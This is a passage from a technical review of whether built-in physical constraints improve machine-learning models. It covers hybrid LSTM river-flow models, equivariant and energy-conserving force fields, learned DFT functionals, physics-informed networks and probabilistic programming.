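Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket?*, built a hybrid model for 669 British catchments. In it, an LSTM resets the constants of a hand-written model, the Simple Hydrological Model (SHM), every day. SHM is a close relative of HBV and has five stores and eight constants.

They then repeated the experiment with two much worse hand-written parts. One was a single bucket with two constants, which set how fast it drains and how much evaporates. The other, which they called NonSense, routes water in a physically unrealistic order. Rain goes first into the slow deep store, then into a quicker one, and only then into the soil, from which it runs to the river, so storm water has no fast route. If the hand-written part constrained the hybrid, these changes should have made it much less accurate.

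| Hand-written part | NSE, fixed constants | NSE, constants reset daily | Hybrid's correlation with soil moisture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHM | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| NonSense | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

An LSTM with no hand-written part scored 0.87. With fixed constants, the three structures rank as a hydrologist would expect. When the network resets the constants, the bucket overtakes SHM, and the absurd model, NonSense, beats the ordinary calibrated SHM in 60% of catchments. NonSense might have done better if the researchers had not imposed lower limits on its constants, because some of the constants reached those limits.

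This can happen because the bucket's outflow is $S/k$, where $S$ is the water it holds and the network may set $k$ anywhere between 1 and 500. With 100 millimetres in the bucket, the network can produce any outflow from 0.2 to 100 millimetres that day. The bucket still conserves water, but it no longer has a fixed rule for how fast it drains.

Resetting the constants daily explains only part of the improvement over fixed constants, because the researchers calibrated the fixed versions one catchment at a time but trained the hybrids on all catchments together. This difference doesn't affect comparisons among the three hybrids, which are the ones that matter here. Human interference doesn't explain the result. On 60 nearly natural catchments large enough for daily data, the LSTM and the bucket hybrid both scored 0.88, the SHM hybrid scored 0.87, and the SHM alone still scored 0.76.

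The SHM hybrid also failed badly more often than the LSTM, scoring below zero in 44 catchments compared with the LSTM's 3. Thirty-seven of those 44 were also among the worst for the SHM alone, so Acuña Espinoza and colleagues suspect errors in the input data. This fits the American results, since the hybrid, unlike the LSTM, has to account for every recorded millimetre.

Supporters of hybrids often reply that these models can estimate quantities they were never trained on, such as soil moisture. The last column of the table shows how well the models' soil stores correlate with soil moisture in ERA5-Land, a reconstruction of past land conditions. The SHM hybrid scores 0.86, but the SHM with fixed constants also scores 0.86, and NonSense scores 0.85. Rain wets the soil and evaporation dries it, and every model receives both as inputs, so almost any store will rise and fall at about the right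 times. The correlation also does not measure the amount of water, because the researchers rescaled the data to run from 0 to 1. Another group had already used a small extra model to estimate soil moisture from a plain LSTM's memory cells and reached 0.90, though that extra model needs some soil-moisture data for training.

### How the network cancels the physics

In one catchment in the British experiment, the constants set by the network followed the seasons. The network raised the two constants that control how much water stays in the soil during dry periods and lowered them during wet periods, which might reflect something real about the ground. In another catchment, most of the constants jumped from day to day while the score rose from 0.73 to 0.90. Soil properties don't change that fast, so the network must have been using the constants to correct the flow directly.

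Álvarez Chaves and colleagues turned this observation into a measurement. If the hand-written part is right, its constants should stay constant and the network should have little to do. They therefore measured how much the network's hidden states vary over the test period. These are the numbers, 64 of them in the main study, that the network passes on each day. The measure is their joint entropy:

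$$H(X) = -\int p(x)\,\log p(x)\,dx$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the hidden states. States that range widely have high entropy, and states that hardly move have low entropy. For continuous quantities the value can be negative, so only differences matter.

The first experiments used invented rivers, for which the true equations were known. The flow came from one store with outflow $S^{\beta}/k$, using $\beta = 1.2$ and $k = 24$, and several hybrids had to reproduce it. When the hand-written part had the right form, the network recovered the true constants and kept them almost constant. When the hand-written part was $S/k$, without the exponent, the network varied $k$ to compensate. To match the true outflow, $k$ has to be about 15 when the store holds 10 millimetres and about 10 when it holds 100. A third hybrid had an unnecessary threshold in its equation, and the network set it to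 zero. Entropy distinguished the right equation from the wrong one, but NSE could not have, because all these hybrids predicted the flow almost perfectly.

Measured by entropy, the hand-written part usually made the network's task harder on the real British rivers. The median entropy was −151 for the plain LSTM, −128 for the NonSense hybrid, −113 for the SHM hybrid and −111 for the bucket hybrid. The gap of 38 between the LSTM and the SHM hybrid would result if each of the 64 hidden states ranged about 1.8 times as widely in the hybrid. The plain LSTM had the lowest entropy in 91% of the 671 catchments, and the SHM hybrid had the lowest in 8.

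In one catchment, the network reduced the NonSense model's three stores, which were arranged in an absurd order, to roughly one store with a delay. It adjusted the deep store's constant so that the store's level stayed nearly flat and water passed through almost as if the store weren't there. It also kept the soil's capacity close to the amount of water already in the soil, so new water spilled over and ran straight on to the river. In the same catchment, the network also left the SHM's deep store unused, although this wasn't visible in the hybrid's predicted flow.

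Low entropy alone therefore doesn't show whether the network uses the physics or bypasses it, so a modeller also has to look at the constants. The NonSense hybrid had the lowest median entropy of the three, probably because its structure was easy to rearrange. The comparison is also harder to interpret on real rivers than on invented ones, because the models did not predict the real rivers equally well.

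Giving the network less freedom does not solve the problem. When Álvarez Chaves and colleagues allowed only one of the SHM's eight constants to vary, the hybrid predicted slightly better than the fixed model and clearly worse than the fully flexible hybrid. Its entropy was the highest of all, since the network was now correcting the whole model through a single constant. A flexible part absorbs any error it can correct, as the discrepancy term does in statistics. The researchers also ran the hand-written model first and fed its output to an LSTM. This predicted almost as well as the plain LSTM, and the NonSense output reduced the network's entropy in nearly 80% of catchments.

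### Better hand-written equations

These hybrids started from conventional structures, so their results don't show whether a better structure would have helped. Farmani and colleagues added processes one by one to a network that conserves water, and tested each version on 15 catchments. They measured skill by the Kling–Gupta efficiency, which combines correlation, variability and average flow and isn't comparable with NSE. Median skill rose from about 0.62 for the simplest version to 0.77 for the most elaborate. An LSTM still had a slightly higher median, but the best of the hand-structured models beat it in 7 of the 15 catchments. In some catchments the extra processes didn't improve skill, presumably because they matter little there.

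The reverse experiment starts from a complete hand-written model and replaces some of its processes with neural networks. Adombi describes a version of EXP-HYDRO, a simple conventional model, in which researchers replaced one to four processes and kept the rest of the structure. Models with learned flow equations have come close to LSTM accuracy. It is harder to tell which replacement improved accuracy, because an error in a learned snowmelt equation, for example, changes the soil moisture and every flow that depends on it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *From prediction improvement to uncertainty propagation structure* that hydrologists still poorly understand how such errors spread through a model.

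The strongest evidence for hand-written equations came in November 2026. Xia (2026), in *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, built a model called CaRT+ with 14 state variables and 35 constants per catchment. The constants don't change over time, and no network intervenes from day to day. These are the median NSE scores for single models on years held back from fitting:

| Catchments | CaRT+ | LSTM | Second LSTM variant |
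|---|---|---|---|
| 602 in Britain | 0.863 | 0.869 | 0.862 |
| 593 in the United States | 0.765 | 0.751 | 0.754 |
| 505 in Australia | 0.778 | 0.762 | 0.753 |

Averages of three LSTMs still beat the corresponding CaRT+ average by 0.003 to 0.012. This gap is much smaller than in the British experiment of 2024, where the hand-written model trailed the LSTM by 0.11.

Most of the improvements deal with a problem of scale. An equation that is right for one patch of soil can fail for a catchment made of many different patches. Suppose half the ground can hold 50 millimetres of water and the other half 150. If 80 millimetres fall on dry ground, a model that uses the average capacity of 100 predicts no overflow, but the shallow half overflows by 30 millimetres, or 15 millimetres averaged over the catchment. Xia therefore writes the equations for a distribution of capacities. Other improvements add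 variables, such as vegetation activity, that don't represent stored water but change how fast water moves.

Xia developed CaRT+ from a model with 11 constants by finding places where it failed and taking a possible explanation from the literature. AI agents helped to build and test each change. A change stayed in the model if it improved predictions on a development set, either overall or for some kinds of catchment without an overall loss. Every equation has a stated physical reason, but the choice of equations depended on data, so the structure is in a sense partly learned. This makes the Australian catchments an important test, because they played no part in the development and are drier than the others. CaRT+ kept its advantage there, which suggests that the changes do not just fit peculiarities of British and American rivers.

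CaRT+ also suggests that much of the earlier gap came from the particular equations in use. LSTMs had shown that the weather records contained more information than conventional models were using, and some hydrologists suspected that no compact set of equations could extract it. A more flexible structure can also provide some of the accuracy that came from daily constants. Xia points to an American hybrid that runs 16 copies of HBV in parallel and averages them. It scores within 0.02 of the LSTM, and letting the constants vary daily adds only 0.018 to its score.

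### Errors that a flow score misses

Nearly all these experiments judged a model by its predicted flow alone, which can hide large errors. *HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) fitted two simple models to the same artificial flow record. One conserved water and scored an NSE of 0.97. The other lost 15% of its incoming water to an unreported sink and still scored 0.93. Hydrologists commonly rate anything above 0.75 as very good.

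Researchers built 37 tests of how river-flow models respond to controlled changes. In one, a storm falls on a wet catchment and then on a dry one, and the wet one should produce more runoff. They tested 32 models, including 3 reference models built to be physically exact. Among models to which at least five tests applied, only those three passed every applicable test. Conventional hand-written models passed 76% of the tests that applied to them, and AI-based models passed 74%.

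The near tie is weaker evidence than it seems, because five of the seven AI-based models were snapshots of a single mass-conserving network at different stages of training, and the one LSTM could be run on only 11 of the 37 tests because it outputs only flow. Individual failures are more informative. The LSTM failed 6 of its 11 tests. Adding 120 millimetres of rain lowered its predicted flow on at least one later day, and after two years without rain it still predicted a steady flow of 0.3 millimetres a day. Hand-written models also failed in odd ways. One stored 363 millimetres of water in soil that could hold 320. When the testers withdrew 380 millimetres for irrigation over ten years, 20 of the 27 models that could be tested this way showed no change in their water accounts.

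The mass-conserving snapshots balanced their water almost exactly, but each still failed between two and six other tests. The worst snapshot predicted less runoff from a wetter catchment than from a drier one in the same storm. A hybrid built around HBV failed six tests, and in one run it produced 10,040 millimetres of river flow from 8,686 millimetres of rain. Enforcing one conservation law leaves most of a model's behaviour unconstrained, and a hand-written core doesn't guarantee that this behaviour will be correct.

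Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling*, trained a mass-conserving network with no separate snow store on a mountain catchment in Colorado, where winter snow feeds the river in early summer. The network sent much of the winter precipitation to its loss channel, with losses peaking in February, while the real snowpack kept growing until about April. By June the network had too little water left and predicted too little flow.

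A second version could also create or remove water outside the balance. It too discarded winter water, but then added water back in May and June, when the simulated flow would otherwise have been too low. Its NSE at the outlet was 0.81, against 0.76 for the strict version. The network had learned to offset one false flow with another, so the better match at the outlet did not mean that relaxing the law had improved the physics.

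The training method may be partly at fault. For each day of training, the strict version started with empty stores and used only the previous 60 days of weather, so it could not use January's snowfall to predict river flow in June. The relaxed version used 180 days and still formed no clear snow store, so a longer weather record was evidently not enough. Wang and colleagues recommend adding explicit equations for snow and energy, which conventional models have had for decades.

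### Scarce data, ungauged rivers and extreme weather

Pooling data from hundreds of rivers favours networks, so results from the large datasets may understate the value of hand-written structure. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues consider it an open question how well hybrids perform on small datasets. In the Colorado catchment, an LSTM trained on 31 years of data from that river alone scored 0.73, while VIC, a hand-written model calibrated on most of the same period, scored 0.78. This is consistent with the theory that hand-written models do better than networks when data are scarce, but it is only one river, and VIC also used maps of soil and vegetation that the LSTM didn't have.

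Enforcing conservation gave mixed results there. It lowered the score of the network trained on the single river from 0.73 to 0.68. When the researchers trained on 532 catchments together, it raised the score on the Colorado river from 0.76 to 0.80, and the version with a relaxed balance reached 0.85. If a true law helped mainly by making up for missing data, it should have raised the score in the single-river case. The reason it didn't may be the missing snow store, since enforcing conservation can't make a model route water correctly through a process it lacks.

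The comparison is harder to judge for rivers without gauges. Both hybrids and LSTMs have worked on them, and LSTMs already support flood forecasts for ungauged rivers worldwide. A network trained on many similar catchments can transfer what it learned, so the lack of a local record doesn't automatically favour hand-written equations. Rivers unlike any in the training set are a harder case.

A hand-written limit ought to help most in extreme rain. HydroTuring increased the largest storm in an artificial record up to tenfold, which added 526 millimetres of rain. The LSTM predicted that only 35 millimetres of this would reach the river, although the soil could hold no more than 320. A simple bucket model predicted that between 56% and 100% of the added rain would reach the river, and the hybrid built around HBV also passed this test. The test may be somewhat unfair to the LSTM, which had to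 treat an invented catchment as an average one and use substitutes for some of its usual inputs. Its failure could come from unfamiliar conditions in general as much as from the missing physics.

Researchers dispute the evidence from real floods. HydroTuring reports that LSTMs tend to deteriorate more than well-calibrated process-based models on events beyond their training record, but Frame and colleagues list extrapolation to extreme events among the strengths of deep learning. Both papers cite the same 2022 study, which Frame led, for these opposite claims.

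The LSTM also responded too weakly to warming. If rainfall stays the same and the air warms by 3 degrees, more water should evaporate and less should reach the river. The LSTM's predicted flow fell by 0.088 millimetres for each extra millimetre of water that the air could take up, compared with 0.20 in the bucket model. Its response was stronger when the testers also updated the catchment's climate attributes, which normally stay fixed. The network had apparently learned part of the effect of climate from differences between warm and cold places, so warming only the daily weather inputs produces too small a change in flow.

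## Controlled experiments on symmetries, conservation laws and exact constraints

Most of what hydrologists write into a river model applies only to rivers. Physicists can write down much more general constraints, such as that a molecule's energy doesn't depend on which way the molecule faces, or that an isolated group of atoms neither gains nor loses energy. Even constraints this general can fail to improve a world model's accuracy, for three reasons. A constraint may be false at the scale of the model. Matter can't vanish, for example, but water can leave a catchment without passing a gauge. A constraint may also be true but so easy to learn from data that writing it in adds little, or it may be true but make the model harder to train. Simulated objects, atoms and electrons are well suited to testing which explanation applies, because researchers know the underlying laws and can compute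 large amounts of training data.

### How a network respects rotation

Suppose a network predicts the energy of a water molecule and the force on each of its atoms. If someone turns the molecule by 90 degrees, the energy should stay the same (invariance) and the force arrows should turn with the molecule (equivariance). For a network $f$, an input $x$ and a rotation $g$, equivariance means

$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

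Ordinary networks don't have this property. A common step in them replaces negative numbers with zero. This changes the arrow (1, −1) into (1, 0), and a quarter turn anticlockwise then gives (0, 1). Turning the original arrow first gives (1, 1), which the step leaves unchanged. The two results differ, so the network has to learn from examples how its answers should turn when its inputs do.

The simplest way to build in rotational symmetry is to give the network only distances and angles, which rotation doesn't change. Other designs pass vectors from layer to layer but allow only operations that commute with rotation, such as adding two vectors or multiplying a vector by a number computed from lengths and angles. Building in the symmetry can greatly reduce how much the network has to learn. For example, a term coupling four bonds has 625 components without the symmetry and 5 with it (Lysogorskiy,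 Bochkarev and Drautz, 2026, *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*).

### Data and computation in simulated collisions

In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) tested whether building in symmetry still helps when data and computing power are plentiful. They simulated 400,000 scenes in which 3 to 10 rigid objects fall and collide. A network received the objects' surfaces at two moments and had to predict where they would be at the next. They compared a standard transformer, the general-purpose design behind most language models, with a transformer built to be equivariant under rotations, translations and reflections.

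The symmetry holds here only because the networks received the direction of gravity as an input that rotates with the scene. If "down" were fixed and missing from the inputs, the constraint would be false. Even the standard transformer had some hand-written structure. Both networks ignored the order of the surface pieces and had to move each object as a rigid whole, which improved accuracy substantially in early trials.

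With practically unlimited data, the error $L$ fell as a power of the training computation $C$, counted in arithmetic operations:

$$L_{\text{standard}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}}, \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}$$

Between $10^{16}$ and $10^{19}$ operations, the equivariant network's error was about half that of the standard transformer. The standard transformer needs about 13 times as much computation to halve its error, according to the first formula. The exponents are the same within their margins of uncertainty, so it isn't clear whether the equivariant network's advantage would grow or shrink with more computation. The advantage may be smaller in practice because the equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently, and two models with the same operation count could differ tenfold in training time.

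Brehmer and colleagues then fixed the computation at $10^{18}$ operations and varied the number of distinct examples from roughly 370 to 37 million. The equivariant network's lead widened as examples became scarcer. But the standard transformer caught up on small datasets when they trained it on randomly rotated, shifted and reflected copies for thousands of passes through the data. This matches what Mei and colleagues proved for kernel methods. When they used each example only once, the copies made no difference and the equivariant network stayed ahead. Transformed copies can make up for a shortage of data, but in this experiment they didn't remove the equivariant network's advantage in computation.

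### Which symmetries a network can learn

Chemists face the same choice when they model the forces between atoms. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces but are too slow for long simulations of many atoms, so researchers train networks on the results and run the simulations with those. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) estimate how many transformed copies of a structure a network would need in order to learn each symmetry. They assume that the energy can change noticeably when an atom moves 0.1 ångström, about a tenth of the length of a short chemical bond.

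| Symmetry | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| Inversion through a point | 2 |
| Rotation | about 20,000 |
| Translation, in a repeating cell 10 ångström wide | about 1,000,000 |
| Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, or about $3 \times 10^{32}$ |

The figure for rotation comes from an atom 4 ångström from the centre, which can lie anywhere on a sphere with an area of about 200 square ångström. Dividing that area into patches of 0.1 by 0.1 ångström gives 20,000 patches. A large dataset already contains many similar groups of atoms facing different ways, so it covers some of these orientations. Nearly all modern networks have translation and reordering symmetry built in, and the main dispute is over rotation.

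Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, argue that building in rotational symmetry matters more as models grow. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecular structures. Ten times as much data roughly halved the error of the network without rotational symmetry, but cut the error of eSEN, the equivariant network with the most detailed angular information, by about 82%. Ten times as much computation cut their errors by 28% and 60% respectively. Training the unconstrained network on rotated copies, or penalising it for breaking the symmetry, didn't change how quickly its error fell with computation. This is consistent with the theory that a true law helps less as data accumulate, because the absolute gap between two errors can shrink while their ratio grows.

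But exact symmetry can't explain most of this difference. Three of the four networks respect rotation exactly, yet their error falls at very different rates as computation increases, with exponents of 0.17, 0.26 and 0.40. The unconstrained network's exponent is 0.14, close to the simplest equivariant network's 0.17. Much of eSEN's advantage must therefore come from its richer description of angles or from other differences in design. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh limited each model to what fits on one graphics processor, so the results may not hold for the largest models.

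### Public rankings of force models

Matbench Discovery, a public benchmark for models of crystals, compares the competing designs at larger scale. Its combined score, which has a maximum of 1, measures how well a model finds stable crystals and predicts their shapes and how they conduct heat. In February 2026, EPFL's *A New Reference Model for Machine-Learning–Driven Materials Discovery* (2026) reported that PET-OAM-XL, which has no built-in rotational symmetry, had reached first place. By late November it was eighth with a score of 0.898, and the leader, DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT, had 0.913.

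The rankings also involve a second constraint, the conservation of energy. In a conservative model, the network predicts only the energy $E$, and the force on atom $i$ is the rate at which the energy falls as that atom moves:

$$F_i = -\nabla_i E$$

When a model derives forces from a predicted energy, those forces do no net work if the atoms return to their starting positions, so the atoms can't keep gaining energy by moving in a loop. A direct-force model outputs the forces without deriving them from an energy. This is two to three times faster, but the forces needn't correspond to any energy.

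| Model | Rotation | Forces | Fitted constants | Score | Heat-conduction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EquiformerV3 | Built in | From energy | 30 million | 0.902 | 0.118 |
| GRACE-3L | Built in | From energy | 42 million | 0.900 | 0.121 |
| PET-OAM-XL | Learned | From energy | 730 million | 0.898 | 0.119 |
| ORB v3 | Learned | From energy | 26 million | 0.861 | 0.210 |
| EquiformerV2 | Built in | Direct | 87 million | 0.558 | 1.771 |

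The first three models used the same training data, about 113 million structures, and their scores are nearly equal. At this scale a network can evidently learn rotation well enough, although PET-OAM-XL has at least 17 times as many constants as the other two. A model with more constants doesn't necessarily take more computation to run. Bigi and colleagues, who develop PET, find that unconstrained models run fast but often need more passes through the data in training. Lysogorskiy and colleagues, who develop GRACE, reply that exact symmetry needn't be given up to save computation, because newer algorithms have made it efficient enough.

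Dropping energy conservation seems to do more harm. EquiformerV2 identifies stable crystals almost as well as PET-OAM-XL, but its heat-conduction error is 1.77. The scale runs from 0 to 2, according to Matbench Discovery's *MLFF Phonon Modeling Metrics*. Heat conduction depends on how the forces change when atoms move slightly, so small inconsistencies matter. The 41 highest-ranked models all derive their forces from an energy. EquiformerV2 dates from 2024 and differs from the newer models in other ways too, so the ranking can't show how much of its error comes from predicting forces directly.

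Most of these models also include direct interactions only between atoms within about 6 ångströms of each other. This is an approximation, since electrical forces act over much longer distances. The benchmark tests only bulk inorganic crystals, so it provides little evidence about liquids, surfaces or molecules, where the approximation may reduce accuracy more.

### Energy conservation in long simulations

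A simulation recomputes the forces at every small step, so tiny gains of energy can accumulate. *From Evaluation to Design* (2026) tested three versions of one network over 100,000 steps, which covered 100 trillionths of a second. The version that predicted forces directly didn't conserve energy. Neither did a version that derived its forces from an energy but considered only a fixed number of nearest neighbours, because the predicted energy jumped when one atom replaced another on the list of neighbours. A third version, in which neighbours entered and left the list smoothly, did conserve energy. Deriving the forces from an energy was therefore not enough to guarantee conservation.

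Energy conservation is also harder to learn than rotation. Bigi and colleagues know of no simple way to teach it with transformed copies of the training data. In a conservative model, moving atom A changes the force on atom B in exactly the way that moving B changes the force on A. Checking this for every pair of atoms during training would take too much computation, so a direct-force model comes close to conserving energy only if its forces are accurate.

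Small violations of rotational symmetry are easier to correct. A simulation can turn the atoms to a new random orientation before each force calculation, which prevents a consistent error from building up. The violations can even help when a crystal starts in a perfectly symmetrical but unstable arrangement. An exactly equivariant model computes forces with the same symmetry, which can leave the atoms stuck there. Small errors in a model that is only approximately equivariant can move them out of it.

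Accurate direct-force models have almost no drawbacks for finding a structure's resting shape, but for simulations over time, *The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, 2024) recommends using them only alongside conservative forces. A modeller can save time by training a network on direct forces first, then fine-tuning it to derive its forces from an energy. The simulation can then use direct forces for most steps and conservative forces every few steps. *Faster Molecular Dynamics with Neural Network Potentials via Distilled Multiple Time-Stepping* (2026) develops this approach, and builds rotational symmetry and the cancellation of forces between atoms into the fast model so that it closely matches the conservative one.

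### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is the best-known case of developers removing a hand-designed symmetry. AlphaFold 2 (2021) represented each amino acid, the building block of a protein, as a rigid piece with a position and an orientation. A specially designed module then refined the pieces in the same way regardless of the whole protein's orientation. AlphaFold 3 (2024) replaced that module with a network that starts from random atomic positions and gradually removes the noise. The network works on ordinary coordinates and learns to handle rotation from randomly rotated copies. Brehmer and colleagues cite AlphaFold 3 as a prominent project whose developers found no benefit in an equivariant design.

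AlphaFold 3 shows that a system can predict protein structures very well without the symmetry built in, but not that the symmetry had been holding AlphaFold 2 back. The developers also changed how the system processes related protein sequences, switched to a different training objective and extended the system to DNA, RNA and small molecules. The module treated each amino acid as a rigid piece, which suits a protein but not an arbitrary drug molecule, so they had a reason to drop it even if its symmetry was useful. A controlled test would compare an equivariant denoising network with the ordinary one while keeping the rest of AlphaFold 3 the same.

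### Exact constraints on electron energies

Most force models learn from calculations made with density functional theory (DFT), a method that calculates a material's energy from the density of its electrons. DFT would be exact if chemists knew the formula for one term, the exchange-correlation functional, which accounts for subtle interactions among the electrons. They don't, but they have proved many facts about it, called exact constraints. For example, the term for two molecules very far apart must equal the sum of the terms for each molecule alone.

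The SCAN functional, which Sun, Ruzsinszky and Perdew published in 2015, satisfies all 17 known constraints that a functional of its kind can satisfy. It uses only local information about the electrons, such as their density at each point and how steeply the density changes there. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, took a different approach. Their functional, Microsoft's Skala, imposes only a few constraints and learns the rest from about 400,000 energy differences, which they obtained from much more expensive calculations. It has the form

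$$E_{\text{xc}} = -\frac{3}{4}\left(\frac{6}{\pi}\right)^{1/3} \int \left(\rho_\uparrow^{4/3} + \rho_\downarrow^{4/3}\right) f_\theta \, dr$$

where $\rho_\uparrow$ and $\rho_\downarrow$ are the densities of electrons with opposite spins, and $f_\theta$ is a neural network with a bounded output. The bound keeps the energy above a known lower limit. The power of 4/3 gives the right behaviour when someone squeezes the electron cloud: at half the width, the integral doubles if $f_\theta$ stays the same, just as the exact energy nearly does at very high density. The design also ensures that the energies of distant molecules add up.

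The table compares Skala with r²SCAN and with two hand-written functionals that have about a dozen constants fitted to data. r²SCAN is a revision of SCAN that is easier to compute and keeps nearly all of its constraints. The energy error is a weighted average over 55 sets of chemical problems. The dipole error measures how well each functional predicts how charge is spread across a molecule.

| Functional | Energy error (kcal/mol) | Dipole error (%) |
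|---|---|---|
| r²SCAN | 7.25 | 8.95 |
| B97M-V, fitted, local information | 5.56 | 11.54 |
| ωB97M-V, fitted, costlier non-local information | 3.23 | 5.84 |
| Skala | 2.80 | 4.43 |

Skala has the lowest error on both measures, and it takes about as much computation to run as r²SCAN on a graphics processor. But the constraints in r²SCAN are true, so they can't be limiting its accuracy. Its restriction to local information is the more likely cause, since the exact functional also depends on the density elsewhere. When Luise and colleagues removed the part of Skala that combines information from different places, its error on a smaller set of problems roughly doubled. If the same holds for the full set, a purely local Skala would do about as well as B97M-V.

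B97M-V, which was fitted to energies, predicts them better than r²SCAN, which was built to satisfy exact constraints. But r²SCAN predicts dipoles better, and its errors in the bond lengths of heavier elements are about half as large (0.012 against 0.023 ångström). Fitting a formula to energies can make its predictions of other quantities worse, but this is less likely if the formula must also satisfy known facts about electrons.

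Skala also learned one constraint that its form doesn't impose. Electrons avoid one another, and this must raise their kinetic energy. When Luise and colleagues trained Skala only on the energies needed to break molecules into atoms, it mostly violated this rule in tests on single atoms. When they trained it on the full range of data, it satisfied the rule consistently. A version trained without data on reaction barriers or weak attractions between molecules was only about as accurate as functionals simpler than r²SCAN, so a carefully constrained formula can still be the better choice when training data is narrow.

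Even Skala learns only a small part of the calculation. The rest of DFT is still written by hand, including the electrostatic forces that account for much of the energy. A separate correction for weak long-range attraction is also hand-written. Luise and colleagues credit the hand-written framework with helping Skala work on molecules larger than those in its training data.

### Physics-informed networks

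A true law can also make a model worse by making it harder to train. The clearest examples are physics-informed neural networks, which learn the solution to a known equation. The network takes a place and a time and outputs a quantity such as temperature. Training penalises it for missing the known starting and boundary values and for violating the equation at many sampled points. The penalty makes the equation a soft constraint, and this method can fail even on simple equations.

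Consider a wave that moves at speed $\beta$ without changing shape:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + \beta \frac{\partial u}{\partial x} = 0$$

If the wave starts as $\sin x$, the exact solution is $\sin(x - \beta t)$. Suppose a network outputs a wave with the right shape but a speed 10% too low. Its average squared violation of the equation is 0.005 when $\beta = 1$, but 4.5 when $\beta = 30$. A network that outputs zero everywhere satisfies the equation exactly, and its only error is an average squared error of 0.5 on the starting wave. With equal weights on the two errors, the nearly correct wave therefore has a lower total penalty than the zero output when $\beta = 1$, but a higher one when $\beta = 30$. The exact solution has the lowest penalty in both cases, but training may not reach it.

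*Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* (2021) found this kind of failure in experiments on the same equation. As $\beta$ increased, the penalty became a more complicated function of the network's weights, and training got stuck. *Critical Investigation of Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks* (2022) attributes such failures to the mismatch in size between the penalties for the equation and for the boundary values. *Investigating and Mitigating Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks (PINNs)* (2022) rules out the alternative explanation that the networks were too simple to represent the solution.

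Researchers disagree about what goes wrong in training. The earlier papers describe a rugged loss landscape in which the optimiser gets trapped. *FP64 is All You Need* (2025) instead found a fairly smooth landscape, with no barrier between the failed answer and the true one, and concluded that training had stopped too early. It recommends 64-bit arithmetic instead of the usual 32-bit, so that the optimiser can still detect very small improvements. In both explanations, the equation is correct and the optimisation is at fault.

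A modeller can check whether the training or the equation is at fault by solving the same equation with a conventional numerical method. If that solution matches the observations and the network's doesn't, the modeller should keep the equation and change the training. If an accurate numerical solution also misses the observations, the equation or its inputs are wrong, and better training won't help.

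## Probabilistic programs and neurosymbolic systems

Much of what people know about the world, such as that sensors break, keys open doors, and letters consist of pen strokes, is easier to write as a program than as an equation. A probabilistic program makes random choices, so each run describes one way things might have happened. A user can condition the program on observations to find out which of those ways are likely. A neurosymbolic system joins explicit programs or rules to a neural network, which usually handles raw input such as images.

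### A sensor that may be broken

Suppose a sensor beside a river reports either "high" or "normal". On any given day there is a 10% chance of a flood and a 5% chance that the sensor is broken. A working sensor is always right, and a broken one reports "high" half the time. As a program, this is:

```
flood   = sample(yes with probability 0.10)
working = sample(yes with probability 0.95)
if working:  chance_high = 1 if flood, otherwise 0
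else:        chance_high = 0.5
observe("high", with probability chance_high)
```

Probabilistic programming languages express models with these two operations, sample and observe, as *Handling JAX* (2026) explains. Today's reading is "high", and there are four possible explanations:

| Explanation | Probability before the reading | Chance of "high" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood, sensor working | 0.095 | 1 | 0.0950 |
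| No flood, sensor working | 0.855 | 0 | 0 |
| Flood, sensor broken | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.0025 |
| No flood, sensor broken | 0.045 | 0.5 | 0.0225 |

The products add up to 0.12, which is the overall probability of a "high" reading. Dividing by it gives the posterior, the probabilities after the reading. The chance of a flood is now 0.0975/0.12, or 81%, and the chance that the sensor is broken has risen from 5% to 21%. In general, for hidden quantities $z$ and observations $x$,

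$$p(z \mid x) = \frac{p(x, z)}{p(x)}, \qquad p(x) = \int p(x, z)\,dz$$

$p(x)$ is hard to compute because it sums over every possible explanation. A program with 40 yes-or-no choices has about a trillion explanations, too many to list unless its structure allows a shortcut. Most languages therefore approximate the posterior.

### How inference works

The simplest approximation is importance sampling. The computer runs the program many times and weights each run by the chance that it would produce the actual observation. In 1,000 runs of the sensor program, about 95 have a flood and a working sensor, and each gets a weight of 1. About 50 have a broken sensor and get a weight of 0.5 each, and the rest get 0. Floods make up about 81% of the total weight. The method needs too many runs when there are many observations. If a typical run has a 1 in 10 chance of matching each of 20 readings, only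 about one run in $10^{20}$ matches them all.

Sequential Monte Carlo advances many copies of the program together and pauses them at each observation, where it drops copies with low weights and duplicates those with high weights. This concentrates computation on promising runs. But if the method drops every copy that represents an explanation at the third observation, it can't easily recover that explanation when the twentieth supports it.

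Markov chain Monte Carlo keeps one complete run and repeatedly proposes small changes to it. In a simple version, the computer always accepts a change to a more probable run and accepts one to a less probable run with a probability equal to the ratio of the two products. The chain eventually visits each explanation in proportion to its posterior probability, but this may take very long. Suppose the chain is at "flood, sensor working" and can change only one choice at a time. To reach "no flood, sensor broken", it has to pass through "flood, sensor broken", a step it accepts only 2.6% of the time (0.0025/0.095). The other route, through "no flood, sensor working", is impossible because a working sensor would not report "high" without a flood.

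A neural network can also learn to propose explanations. The program generates as many training examples as the modeller wants, with the hidden choices known, and the network learns to output likely choices for a given observation. Weighting the network's proposals can correct its errors, unless the network gives an important explanation almost no probability. According to *GenSBI* (2026), scientists can now combine a simulator, a trained network and a Markov chain that refines the network's answers in one software framework.

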